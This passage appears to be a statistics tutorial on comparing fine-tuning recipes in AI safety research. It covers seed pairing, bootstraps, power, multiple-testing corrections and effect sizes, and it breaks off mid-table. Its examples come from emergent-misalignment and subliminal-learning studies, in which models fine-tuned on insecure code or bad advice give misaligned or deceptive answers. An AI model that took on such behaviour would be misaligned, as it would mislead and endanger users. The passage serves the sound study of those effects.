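Researchers often use the same seed numbers in both conditions and analyse the differences within pairs. This removes any variation that the paired runs share, but it halves the degrees of freedom. With three runs per condition, the threshold for significance rises from 2.78 to 4.30 standard errors, so pairing makes significance easier to reach only if the correlation between paired rates exceeds about 0.58. With five runs per condition, the correlation must exceed about 0.31. If the paired rates are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 3 points, pairing three runs per condition raises the difference needed for significance from 6.8 to 10.5 points.

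In LoRA fine-tuning, using the same seed normally gives both models the same starting adapter. If the two datasets are the same size, it may also shuffle them in the same order, although the examples differ. This links the two runs only weakly, and a seed that gives an unusually poor result with bad advice need not do so with harmless data. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (Behbahani, Javanmardi et al., 2026) used four matched seeds for training sets of different sizes, where the same seed can't produce the same sequence of images.

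Pairing is more useful when the seed determines something that affects the results in both conditions. Naseer and colleagues divided their training data among ten simulated organisations and used the seed to give both models in a comparison the same division. In one setting, the score for the worst-served organisation varied by more than 0.25 between divisions, a larger difference than most of the effects in the study. In one experiment, Mao and colleagues gave both models in each of 16 pairs the same sampled responses, random rewards and initial adapter weights.

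A safety researcher can do something similar by drawing a new set of questions for each seed, then training one model on good answers to those questions and the other on bad answers.

The invented study used six different seeds, so its runs are not paired. Its table lists each condition's runs from lowest to highest, and only because of this order would subtracting row by row give three differences of exactly 7 points and a standard error of zero.

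### Bootstraps, mixed models and borrowed information

More elaborate methods can handle prompts and runs together, but they can't make up for having few runs. Applied to the same six rates, with the prompts held fixed, they give noticeably different answers:

| Analysis | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|
| t-test | 0.2 to 13.8 points |
| Bootstrap over runs | 3 to 11 points |
| Mixed model with a normal approximation | 2.2 to 11.8 points |
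| Bayesian model expecting a between-run spread of about 3 points | 1.4 to 12.6 points |
| Bayesian model expecting a spread of about 5 points | −0.8 to 14.8 points |
| t-test with a borrowed variance estimate | 1.9 to 12.1 points |

A hierarchical bootstrap resamples the data at more than one level. *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes one for comparing two ways of removing layers from a model, using five seeds and 200 test articles. Each resample draws five seeds with replacement and one set of 200 articles with replacement, then averages the resulting 1,000 differences. After many resamples, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. The seeds in each resample share one draw of articles because they were all tested on the same articles.

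Other hierarchical versions also resample within each group, which makes them more conservative than resampling only whole groups (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026).

Accounting for variation between training seeds can change a conclusion. Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, trained models on sensor data from homes and measured how well the models' summaries predicted later behaviour. In one control comparison, both conditions drew their training pairs from the same pool, so any true difference should have been close to zero. The estimated difference was +0.0037. When the team averaged the five seeds and resampled only the households, the interval was +0.0004 to +0.0075, an apparent gain that was almost certainly a false positive given the shared pool. When they resampled the seeds as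 well, the interval was −0.0031 to +0.0128, and they reported no effect.

But a bootstrap also understates the uncertainty when there are few runs. It measures spread around the sample's own mean, which makes the spread look smaller, and it doesn't raise the threshold for small samples as a t-test does. If run rates are normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval contains the true difference only about 82% of the time with three runs per condition, and about 88% with five.

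The method is very crude with three paired seeds. One resample in 27 consists of the lowest seed drawn three times, which is more than 2.5% of resamples, so the lower end of the interval is the lowest seed's average. The interval therefore excludes zero whenever the differences for all three seeds have the same sign, which happens by chance one time in four. *Commutator Memory* (2026) tested a correction method on six pairs of datasets, with three seeds and ten trials per seed. Treating the 30 trials as independent gave positive intervals for all six pairs, but resampling whole seeds gave positive intervals for only three. The paper rightly calls three seeds too few for formal inference and presents the intervals as descriptive.

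A mixed model here adds a random effect for each training run to the prompt effects. *A Quantitative Experimental Repeated Measures Study of Training Dynamics* (2026) uses a simple version to compare stages of training, with the random seed as the grouping factor. For balanced data, a linear mixed model with the right degrees of freedom gives the same result as the run-level t-test. Many programs use a normal approximation instead, which changes the p-value from 0.046 to 0.004. Logistic mixed models usually also rely on maximum likelihood, which underestimates the variance between runs when there are only a few. In a linear version of the invented study, this would reduce the standard error to 2.0 points and the p-value to about 0.0005. The software may even estimate the between-run variance as zero, which brings back the pseudo-replication problem.

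A Bayesian hierarchical model combines the data with a prior, a statement of which values were plausible beforehand. With only two to five runs, the prior for the between-run standard deviation strongly influences the result. The two Bayesian rows in the table give this prior as much weight as the invented study's own 4 degrees of freedom. The interval excludes zero if the researcher expects a spread of 3 points but includes it if the researcher expects 5, and both expectations are consistent with published safety studies. The researcher should therefore base the prior on earlier runs where possible and show the result under several priors.

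A simpler way to use earlier runs is to pool their variance with that of the new runs. Suppose a laboratory has trained ten similar recipes with three runs each, and their pooled standard deviation is also 3 points. Those runs add 20 degrees of freedom to the new comparison, which lowers its significance threshold from 2.78 to 2.06 standard errors. The benefit is greatest with two runs per condition, where the difference needed for significance falls from 12.9 points to 6.2.

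Pooling assumes that the recipes are equally variable, but even closely related recipes may not be. Mao and colleagues trained OLMo 2 with coin-flip rewards on two kinds of meaningless prompt, using 32 seeds for each. Accuracy changed by an average of 12.6 points, up or down, when the prompt was a maths instruction followed by random tokens, and by 1.1 points when it was only random tokens. Using the variance from the second recipe to test runs of the first would have made almost any of them look like a real effect.

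### Dividing a budget between training and sampling

The parts of a score introduced earlier show how much each source of variation contributes to the comparison. With S runs per condition, n prompts and K responses from each run to each prompt, the variance of the difference between the two condition means is

$$\text{Var} = 2\left(\frac{\sigma_R^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{CP}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{RP}^2}{Sn} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{SnK}\right)$$

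The general prompt effect cancels out, as in the earlier paired comparisons. Collecting more responses shrinks only the last term. Adding prompts shrinks every term except the run effect, which shrinks only with more training runs.

The table applies the formula to the invented study, with three runs, 100 prompts and ten responses. The standard deviations are assumptions, chosen to match the observed spread of the run rates and the correlations used earlier for prompts.

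| Source | Standard deviation | Contribution to the variance (squared points) |
|---|---|---|
| Run effect | 2.7 points | 5.0 |
| Condition-by-prompt effect | 12.2 points | 3.0 |
| Run-by-prompt effect | 7.1 points | 0.3 |
| Response noise | 31 points | 0.6 |

The total variance is 9.0, so the standard error is 3.0 points. The run-level t-test gave 2.45 because it leaves out the condition-by-prompt effect. All six models answered the same 100 prompts, so comparing their rates can't show how the difference would change with other prompts. The t-test's standard error therefore applies to claims about new runs on these prompts, while 3.0 points applies to claims about new runs and new prompts of the same kind.

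Changing the design while keeping the same assumptions shows where extra effort helps:

| Runs per condition | Prompts | Responses per prompt | Answers per condition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 4.0 points |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 3,000 | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 30,000 | 2.9 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 2.4 points |
| 6 | 500 | 1 | 3,000 | 1.9 points |
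| 10 | 300 | 1 | 3,000 | 1.8 points |

Collecting ten times as many answers to the same prompts barely changes the standard error. Spreading the original number of answers over 1,000 prompts reduces it more and adds little work beyond writing the prompts. Reducing it further requires more training runs.

The best number of answers per run depends on the cost of training. If each prompt gets one answer, and the prompts are numerous enough for the condition-by-prompt term to be small, the most efficient number of answers per run is

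$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a run}}{\text{cost of an answer}} \times \frac{\sigma_{RP}^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_R^2}}$$

If a training run costs as much as 10,000 judged answers, this gives about 1,200 answers per run with the variances above. If it costs as much as a million, roughly the ratio in Chang and colleagues' jailbreak study, the number rises to about 12,000. The increase is only tenfold because the number of answers grows with the square root of the cost ratio.

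### How many runs to train

A quick formula for the number of runs per condition that gives 80% power is

$$S \approx \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the true difference, σ is the standard deviation of the run rates, and 0.84 is the value for 80% power. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the formula gives 2.9 runs for a 7-point difference and 15.7 for a 3-point difference.

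The formula treats the standard deviation as known, which causes a large error when there are few runs. With the t-test's higher threshold, three runs per condition give 58% power to detect a 7-point difference, four give 78%, and five give 90%, so the researcher needs five to reach 80%. For a 3-point difference, five runs give 29% power, ten give 56%, and 17 are needed to reach 80%.

These numbers depend heavily on the standard deviation, which the invented study narrows down only to between 1.8 and 8.6 points.

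| True standard deviation of run rates | Runs per condition to detect 7 points | Runs per condition to detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3 | 9 |
| 3 points | 5 | 17 |
| 5 points | 10 | 45 |
| 8 points | 22 | 113 |

Five runs per condition is a sensible minimum for a claim about a training recipe when the expected effect is 7 points or more. It also lets an unpaired permutation test reach a p-value as low as 0.008. Most fine-tuning studies cannot detect a difference of 3 points between recipes unless the recipe is very stable or pairing removes much of the variation. Daga and Ramu report that their design, with three seeds per training scheme, could detect only differences of about four accuracy points.

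### When more runs cost too much

Many fine-tuning runs are cheap, though ten runs of a large model may exceed a project's budget. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested whether models pick up traits from other models' outputs, using five fine-tuning seeds per condition. About 1,094 rounds of data generation, fine-tuning and evaluation took about 518 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards, an average of 28 minutes per round. At that rate, five runs in each of two conditions would take less than five GPU-hours.

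When the target model takes a lot of compute to train, most of the repeat runs can use a smaller model from the same family. Training one of Liu and colleagues' classifiers took 24 GPU-hours with 1 billion parameters and 120 with 8 billion, so five small runs used as much compute as one large run. In their main experiments, Marosi and Antal also ran more seeds on smaller models, with three to five per size for models of up to 64 million parameters and one to three for models of 163 and 431 million. The small runs show whether the effect is consistent and roughly how much it varies. Results from the large model could vary more or less than that, so it is safer to check the estimate with at least two large runs per condition.

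Pooling the variance can also reduce the number of runs needed. With the 20 borrowed degrees of freedom from the earlier example, three runs per condition have 78% power to detect a 7-point difference instead of 58%, which is as good as adding a fourth run to each condition. This works best for a laboratory that repeatedly fine-tunes the same base model and keeps the results of every run.

If none of this is feasible, the researcher can make a narrower claim. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares trained models by resampling 200 prompts and says its test does not cover variation between training seeds. Its intervals are valid for those checkpoints. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) uses three seeds, but it averages their results and resamples only the test problems. It explains that its intervals therefore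 leave out training-seed uncertainty, and it also reports the result for each seed so that readers can see whether the three runs agree.

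## Correcting for many tests and for choices made after seeing the data

Each test so far concerned one comparison, but a single study can contain hundreds. Suppose a researcher compares three kinds of bad advice with harmless data, using two base models, four benchmarks, three checkpoints and two cut-offs for the judge's score. That makes 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 144 tests. If none of the bad advice had any effect, about seven would still be significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

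For k independent tests of differences that don't exist, the probability of at least one false positive is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

*When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* works this out as about 40% for ten tests. For 20 tests it is 64%.

Some tests are easy to overlook. An analysis of variance with three factors, such as training data, training method and base model, tests seven effects: one for each factor, one for each pair of factors and one for all three together. If none of these effects exists, the chance of at least one false positive is about 30%. Saved checkpoints also add to the count. Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models, two seeds, eight checkpoints and two main benchmarks allow nearly 400 comparisons, but their correction covered 23.

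### Three corrections applied to ten p-values

Suppose ten tests give the p-values below. Six are under 0.05. The other columns show the threshold for each p-value under three common corrections.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
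| 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 0.8 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests and uses the result as the threshold for every p-value. With 10 tests the threshold is 0.005, and two of the p-values fall below it. The correction keeps the chance of at least one false positive to at most 0.05, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, 10 × 0.005.

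Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The values 0.001 and 0.004 pass, but 0.012 is above 0.05/8, so the same two results remain significant. If the third p-value were 0.006, it would be significant under Holm's method but not under Bonferroni's.

The looser thresholds don't weaken Holm's guarantee. Suppose there is no true difference in seven of the ten tests. At most three p-values can come before the smallest of those seven, so its threshold is at most 0.05/7. The chance that any of the seven falls below that threshold is at most 5%.

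The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/10. It finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and counts that result, and all those with smaller p-values, as significant. Here that p-value is 0.015, the fourth smallest, so four results pass. A result can pass even if its p-value misses its own threshold. If the sixth p-value were 0.03 instead of 0.04, it would meet its threshold of 0.030, and all six results would pass, including the fifth, which misses its threshold of 0.025.

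Bonferroni and Holm limit the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests the correction covers (the family). Benjamini–Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, which is the share of false positives among the significant results, averaged over many studies, counting a study with no significant results as zero. In a single study with four significant results, any number of them could be false.

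Holm is the better default for the few results a paper will state as findings. It needs no more assumptions than Bonferroni and never yields fewer significant results, though the gain is often small. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) used data with planted effects to test methods for finding bias in language models, and got almost the same results from Holm and Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much smaller share of its findings were correct.

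That trade-off can be worthwhile in exploratory work. *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA* recommends controlling the false discovery rate when researchers will test the candidate effects more rigorously afterwards. A safety team might use this approach to choose which of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories to examine with new training runs.

### Correlated benchmarks

A fine-tuned model that has become more willing to help with fraud will often help with other crimes too, so its scores on different safety benchmarks tend to rise together. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid when scores are correlated, but they become stricter than necessary. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* gives the example of two methods that are really the same. Including both adds no information but makes significance harder to reach. If 20 benchmarks were exact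 copies of each other, the chance of a false positive without correction would be 5%, compared with 64% for independent benchmarks, and Bonferroni would cut it to 0.25%.

*Finding distributions that differ, with false discovery rate control* explains that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for a certain kind of positive dependence. A later version by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers more general dependence, but its thresholds are much lower, so only the smallest of the ten p-values above would pass.

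When tests are correlated, false positives occur together, even if the average error rate is controlled. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* reports that Benjamini–Hochberg sometimes gave many false findings in gene-expression data, and that these were strongly correlated with one another. In a fine-tuning study, one unusually harmful training run can raise the scores on every benchmark, which looks like repeated confirmation. A shared control condition has a similar effect, because if the harmless-data runs happen to be unusually safe, training on any kind of bad advice looks harmful by comparison.

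A permutation test can account for these correlations when all the benchmarks use the same trained models. The researcher reassigns whole models to the two conditions in every possible way. For each reassignment, the researcher calculates a t-value for every benchmark and keeps the largest absolute value. A benchmark's adjusted p-value is the share of reassignments in which this largest value is at least as big as the absolute value of the benchmark's actual t-value. Adding a benchmark that duplicates another therefore barely raises the threshold for significance.

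### Correction with few training runs

A study with few runs may be unable to produce p-values small enough to pass a correction. With five runs per condition, the lowest possible p-value in an ordinary permutation test is 0.0079. Bonferroni multiplies this by the number of tests, which gives 0.048 for six tests and 0.056 for seven, so with seven or more tests no result can pass Bonferroni or Holm at the 0.05 level, however large the effect. With six runs per condition, the limit rises from six tests to 23. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, if two of ten tests reach the five-run minimum, both pass, because the second threshold is 0.010. The test based on the largest t-value can still reach 0.0079 with any number of benchmarks.

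A t-test has no such minimum, but correction reduces its power. If the standard deviation of run rates is 3 points, five runs per condition give a single test 90% power to detect a 7-point difference, but a Bonferroni correction for ten tests lowers that to about 50%. Seven runs per condition raise it to about 80%. Correction also increases the number of benchmark questions needed, though adding questions takes fewer resources than adding runs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons multiplies the number of questions needed by about 2.1.

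Correcting for multiple tests cannot fix a p-value calculated on the wrong unit. In the invented study, pooling the 6,000 answers gave a p-value of about 2 in 100 billion, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for two billion tests. The run-level p-value was 0.046, which would not remain significant after a correction for two tests.

In the earlier example with one run per condition and 1,000 answers per model, the naive test gave false positives 45% of the time. Correcting it for 20 tests raises the difference needed for significance from 3.5 to 5.4 points, but two equally safe recipes will still differ by more than that 24% of the time. Twenty independent comparisons will therefore still almost certainly produce at least one false positive.

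One way to check for this problem is to recalculate the tests as if the records contained less independent information than they seem to. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a study of when to rely on AI judges, did this. One candidate rule had passed the Holm correction but not the Bonferroni correction. It no longer passed Holm when the records were assumed to contain only 75% as much independent information.

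### Which tests form a family

Statisticians disagree about when to correct for multiple tests. Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026) collected the arguments in *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*. Rothman objected that correction causes researchers to miss more real effects, and Althouse proposed reporting every test and letting readers weigh the results. Frane replied that arguments against correction often rest on misconceptions.

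Hoffmann and colleagues propose correcting for multiple tests if, and only if, the paper gives some results more emphasis because their p-values are small. The family is then the set of tests from which those results were picked. Control tests that the paper would report anyway usually stay outside it.

The rule closes a common loophole, which is to skip the correction by arguing that each test addresses a separate hypothesis. Suppose a drug company tests three doses, finds a significant effect only for the third and recommends selling that dose. Hoffmann and colleagues would correct for all three tests, because the company used the p-values to choose which dose to recommend. The same reasoning applies to a researcher who tests three kinds of bad advice and titles the paper after the one that worked.

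*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses a similar definition, a set of tests "among which one could have chosen a winner". Nadaf corrects for multiple tests when comparing several interventions with the same misaligned model, but does not correct a main comparison chosen in advance. This definition is stricter in one respect, because it counts every test a researcher could have picked, even those the paper doesn't emphasise.

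The family of tests to correct for can be larger than the list of results in a paper. Chandrahas ranked nine models on MMLU and highlighted the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, but correctly adjusted for all 36 possible pairs, since any pair could have ended up as neighbours. Three of the eight gaps were not significant after the correction.

Reporting the original p-values beside the corrected ones lets readers decide for themselves which tests to correct together. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with 16 tests for signs of unwritten reasoning. Seven were significant before Holm correction and six after. The test that lost significance was a negative control, included because it should show no effect.

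### Pooled estimates and uncorrected entities

Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026), in *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, fine-tuned four models on Arabic poetry, proverbs or cultural knowledge and measured whether each kind of training helped with the others. They tested every result separately for three seeds, which changed only the order of the answer options. Five of 72 tests had p-values below 0.05, close to the 3.6 expected by chance, so they treated these results as descriptive and based their claims on estimates pooled across the models. However, their eight pairings of training data and benchmark, four models and three seeds would make 96 tests, with 4.8 false positives expected by chance, which supports the same decision.

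But there were also eight pooled estimates. Only one was significant, a 2.33-point gain in understanding idioms after training on poetry (p = 0.021), and the paper presents it as the one reliable effect. Under the rule of emphasis, it needs a correction for eight tests, which raises the p-value to 0.17. It isn't significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction either.

The pooled analysis also resamples the test questions while treating the four models as fixed. The models' gains were −1.1, 1.6, 6.9 and 2.0 points, so most of the average comes from one model. A t-test on these four numbers gives a p-value of about 0.26. The poetry result is worth testing in a new study, but it is weak evidence that training on poetry generally helps models understand idioms.

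*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* explains why it does not correct for multiple tests. It measures whether models pick up a preference for particular animals, actors and politicians, but it claims only that such traits pass between models broadly. It therefore treats each animal or person as one replication, and says that the interval for a single animal or person should not be treated as a significance test.

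This is a good reason as long as the paper gives every animal and person equal weight. It doesn't apply to claims about individual cases. In the paper, one model became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on data meant to promote them. A claim that the effect really reverses for dogs would need a corrected test, because dogs stand out only once all the results are seen.

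The broad claim also needs its own test, with the animals or people as the observations. A sign test on ten animals is significant only if at least nine of the changes are in the same direction, so three exceptions would rule out significance for that model. A test that uses the sizes of the changes might still find an effect. The results of either test would generalise only to similar animals and people, and the researchers chose the actors and politicians partly by their own judgement.

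Some studies of the same effect do make claims about single animals. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports p-values below 0.001 for dolphins and eagles, 0.002 for elephants, 0.026 for wolves and 0.131 for owls, and calls the wolf result significant. With five tests, Holm's threshold for the fourth-smallest p-value is 0.025, so the wolf result narrowly misses it, but it passes under Benjamini–Hochberg, where the threshold is 0.04. A result this close to the threshold is a reason to train more models rather than to choose the more lenient correction.

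### Choices made after seeing results

A correction can cover only the tests that a researcher counts. If someone tries five cut-offs for the judge's score and reports the one with the clearest difference, the paper contains one test, but a difference had five opportunities to appear by chance. The same problem arises when someone reports the most harmful of eight checkpoints, drops a seed because its result looks odd, or trains more runs until the p-value falls below 0.05. Clinical trials that may stop early for a significant result use special corrections for this repeated testing.

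The choice of prompts can matter even more. Schreiber and Goldstein and Nadaf both cite the original emergent-misalignment study, where the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on the eight selected questions and 6% on the 48 fixed in advance.

Selection can create a gap like this from noise alone. Suppose 48 questions all have a true misalignment rate of 6%, and a model answers each one ten times. The eight questions with the most misaligned answers will average a rate of about 18%. With 100 answers per question, that figure falls to about 10%. In practice, some questions draw out more misalignment than others, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap in the original study.

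Collecting new answers to the selected questions helps separate the two explanations. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment, the rate on the same eight questions was 7.5%, down from 20%. Selection may explain part of the drop, but they also used a new training run, and the scoring may have differed. They wrote their own 240 prompts partly to avoid the effects of selection.

The wording of the judge's instructions is another hidden choice. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm and used them to score the same answers from six models. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one prompt (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower rate with another (15.0% against 16.8%), so a researcher who tried both could have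 reported either order. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate with all 12 prompts, so larger differences were less sensitive to the wording.

### Pre-registration, held-out data and alternative analyses

Pre-registration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. For a fine-tuning study, the plan should list the recipes, base models, seeds and prompts, the judge and its exact instructions, and the checkpoint to evaluate. It should also specify how to handle refusals and failed runs, and which tests form a family. For a repeat of the invented study, the main test could be written as "A two-sided t-test will compare the harmful-response rates of five new runs per condition, at the final checkpoint, on 100 listed prompts."

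The researcher can still explore other questions, but should label the results as exploratory. Fine-tuning runs are often quick, so a researcher may already know roughly how an experiment will turn out before writing the analysis plan. Training new runs after writing the plan solves this problem. A plan can also commit the researcher to a bad analysis. If it treats each answer as the unit of analysis, the p-value will be just as wrong as it would be without a plan.

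Choosing a score in advance rules out choosing it to fit the result, but the conclusion can still depend on the score. One experiment in Nadaf's study tested whether training on four kinds of bad data together has a larger effect than adding up four separately trained adapters. On the score Nadaf had chosen in advance, which is based on the probability of misaligned answers, the effect of joint training was larger by 12.6 nats. On a score that also takes account of aligned answers, it was smaller by 9.2 nats, and both intervals exclude zero. A comparison with a mixture of four harmless datasets is more robust, because the bad data had a larger effect on both scores, by 13.0 and 6.3 nats.

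When researchers can't decide everything in advance, they can use one set of prompts to choose the cut-off, checkpoint or most revealing questions, then run the final test once on a held-out set. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured how far fine-tuning shifted three models towards misaligned answers. The average shifts were 0.41 to 0.47 on 50 curated pairs of answers and about 0.29 on ten validation pairs. The effect was therefore about a third smaller on the validation pairs, though ten pairs give only a rough estimate.

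Testing on held-out prompts can't rule out that a result comes from an unusual training run. If a researcher picks the most harmful of five runs, that model will probably score high for harmfulness on new prompts too, because the chance variation in training that made it more harmful also affects its responses to them. A researcher who chooses among runs or checkpoints therefore needs to run a fresh test on newly trained models.

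When several analyses are equally reasonable, the researcher can run them all and report the full range. Three cut-offs, two ways of counting refusals and two judges make 12 versions of one comparison. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) did this on a smaller scale by scoring the same answers with three judges. Its safety training reduced harmful answers under every judge, but which variant of the training worked best depended on the judge. The claim that the training reduces harmful answers is therefore better supported than any claim about the best variant. But agreement among 12 analyses of the same six models is weaker evidence than agreement among 12 separate experiments, because a lucky set of training runs would affect all 12 analyses.

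## Reporting the size of an effect and interpreting a null result

A p-value doesn't show how much less safe one recipe is than another. Researchers can express the size of that difference in several ways, and the same data can look alarming in one and trivial in another.

### Differences, ratios and odds

The risk difference is one rate minus the other, and the risk ratio is one rate divided by the other. The odds ratio is one condition's odds divided by the other's, where the odds are the number of harmful answers for each harmless one. A rate of 24%, for example, gives odds of 0.24/0.76, or 0.32. The table gives all three measures for the invented study and for the GPT-4o models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on secure and insecure code.

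| Measure | 17% against 24% | 0.2% against 7.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 7 points | 7.3 points |
| Risk ratio | 1.41 | 37.5 |
| Odds ratio | 1.54 | 40.5 |

The differences are nearly equal, but the ratios differ by a factor of more than 25. A reader given only the difference can't tell that the secure-code model gave almost no misaligned answers, and a reader given only the ratio can't tell that more than 92% of the insecure-code model's answers were not misaligned.

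Ratios are also unstable when the denominator is near zero. The 0.2% is about 2 answers out of 800, so one fewer misaligned answer would double the ratio. Even if the 800 answers were independent, the Wilson interval for two misaligned answers would run from about 0.07% to 0.9%, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 8 to 110. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf reports a ratio only when the interval for its denominator excludes zero. This rule would exclude the ratio of 37.5, because a bootstrap interval based on two misaligned answers would include zero.

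The opposite problem arises near 100%. If 80% of answers are already harmful, the risk ratio can't exceed 1.25. The ratio also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, Schreiber and Goldstein's secure-code model refused 99.0% of the time and the insecure-code model 98.1%. The ratio of refusals is 0.99, which looks like no change, but the ratio of failures to refuse is 1.9. The benchmark has 313 requests, so the gap is probably three requests.

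Domingues and colleagues divide the increase in a rate by the largest increase that was possible. An increase from 17% to 24% becomes 7/83, or 0.08, and one from 70% to 77% becomes 7/30, or 0.23. This makes it easier to compare behaviours with different starting rates, but it magnifies increases in behaviours that were already common. One of their models, Gemma-4-31B, has a normalized shift of 0.425 for deception. Rates of deception before fine-tuning were between 46% and 70%, so the raw increase was between about 13 and 23 percentage points.

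Logistic models give odds ratios, which readers often mistake for risk ratios. The two are close only when both rates are low. An odds ratio can also change when the researcher averages over prompts. Suppose bad advice raises the harmful-response rate from 10% to 20% on half of the prompts and from 80% to 90% on the other half. The odds ratio is 2.25 in each half, but the overall rates are 45% and 55%, which give an odds ratio of 1.49. A logistic mixed model estimates the 2.25, while a comparison of overall rates gives the 1.49. Converting the model's results back into two rates avoids the confusion.

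### The denominator of a standardized effect

Cohen's d is a difference divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The invented study has several standard deviations to choose from. The middle row of the table uses the correlations assumed earlier for the models with rates of 17% and 24%.

| Standard deviation of | Size | Cohen's d for a 7-point gap |
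|---|---|---|
| Single answers, scored 0 or 1 | 40 points | 0.17 |
| Differences between two models on the same prompt | 25 points | 0.3 |
| Rates of runs of the same recipe | 3 points | 2.3 |

Depending on which standard deviation is used, the same gap gives a d of 0.17, which is below the threshold for a small effect, or 2.3, which is nearly three times the threshold for a large one. A d of 0.17 means that the choice of recipe explains little of why one answer is harmful and another is not, while a d of 2.3 means that changing the recipe matters more than changing the seed. If a paper reports d without naming the standard deviation, readers can't tell which of these is meant.

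The run-level d also depends heavily on luck when there are few runs. If the rates in each condition had a standard deviation of half a point, d would be 14. Nadaf points out more generally that any fixed gap produces an arbitrarily large d as the standard deviation approaches zero.

Standardizing can reverse which of two effects looks larger. On Schreiber and Goldstein's 240 unfinished sentences, the insecure-code GPT-4o scored 13.4 points lower for alignment, on a 100-point scale, than the secure-code version. On the eight original questions, it scored 11.7 points lower. Cohen's d was nonetheless smaller for the sentences (0.60) than for the questions (0.78), because scores on the sentences were more spread out. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the sentences gave a smaller effect because nobody had selected them for interesting results, but the effect was larger in raw points.

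It is usually clearer to report the raw difference with a run-level interval and plot every run. For the invented study, the report would give a difference of 7 points, with the t-test's interval of 0.2 to 13.8, and plot the six rates.

### Cliff's delta and a small effect with a tiny p-value

Cliff's delta compares every value in one group with every value in the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first group's value is higher, minus the share in which it is lower:

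$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(Y > X)$$

Cliff's delta ranges from −1 to 1 and needs no standard deviation, which makes it useful for judge scores that take only a few values. But its value depends on the unit of analysis. For single answers scored 0 or 1, delta equals the risk difference, here 0.07. For the six run rates it is 1, because every bad-advice run has a higher rate than every harmless-data run. It would still be 1 if the two groups were much further apart, and the permutation test's p-value would not change either.

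One of Nadaf's experiments shows that a very low p-value doesn't imply a large effect. The experiment compared insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material. For each dataset, Nadaf calculated the first training step and how strongly it would push the model towards a misaligned answer on each of 75 prompts. The insecure version pushed harder on 69% of the prompts. None of 10,000 random sign flips gave an average difference as large as the real one, so the p-value was 1/10,001, the lowest the test could produce.

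Cliff's delta was only 0.075. If we pick one prompt's value at random from each version, the insecure one is higher about 54% of the time. The average difference was about 7% of the push that both versions had in common. The p-value is so low because the two versions' values have a correlation of 0.99 across prompts, and the paired test removes this shared variation. Delta instead compares every value from one version with every value from the other. If we compare the versions only on the same prompt, the insecure one is higher on 69% of prompts and lower on 31%, which gives a delta of 0.38.

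Nadaf describes the effect as consistent rather than large, and it didn't carry over to behaviour. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. These rates come from only eight questions, so the reversed order is weak evidence on its own.

### The control, the cut-off and the dropped answers

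The size of an effect depends on which model is used for comparison. Schreiber and Goldstein's results for GPT-4o, where higher scores are better, allow both comparisons.

| Benchmark | Insecure code | Secure code | Original model | Gap to secure code | Gap to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
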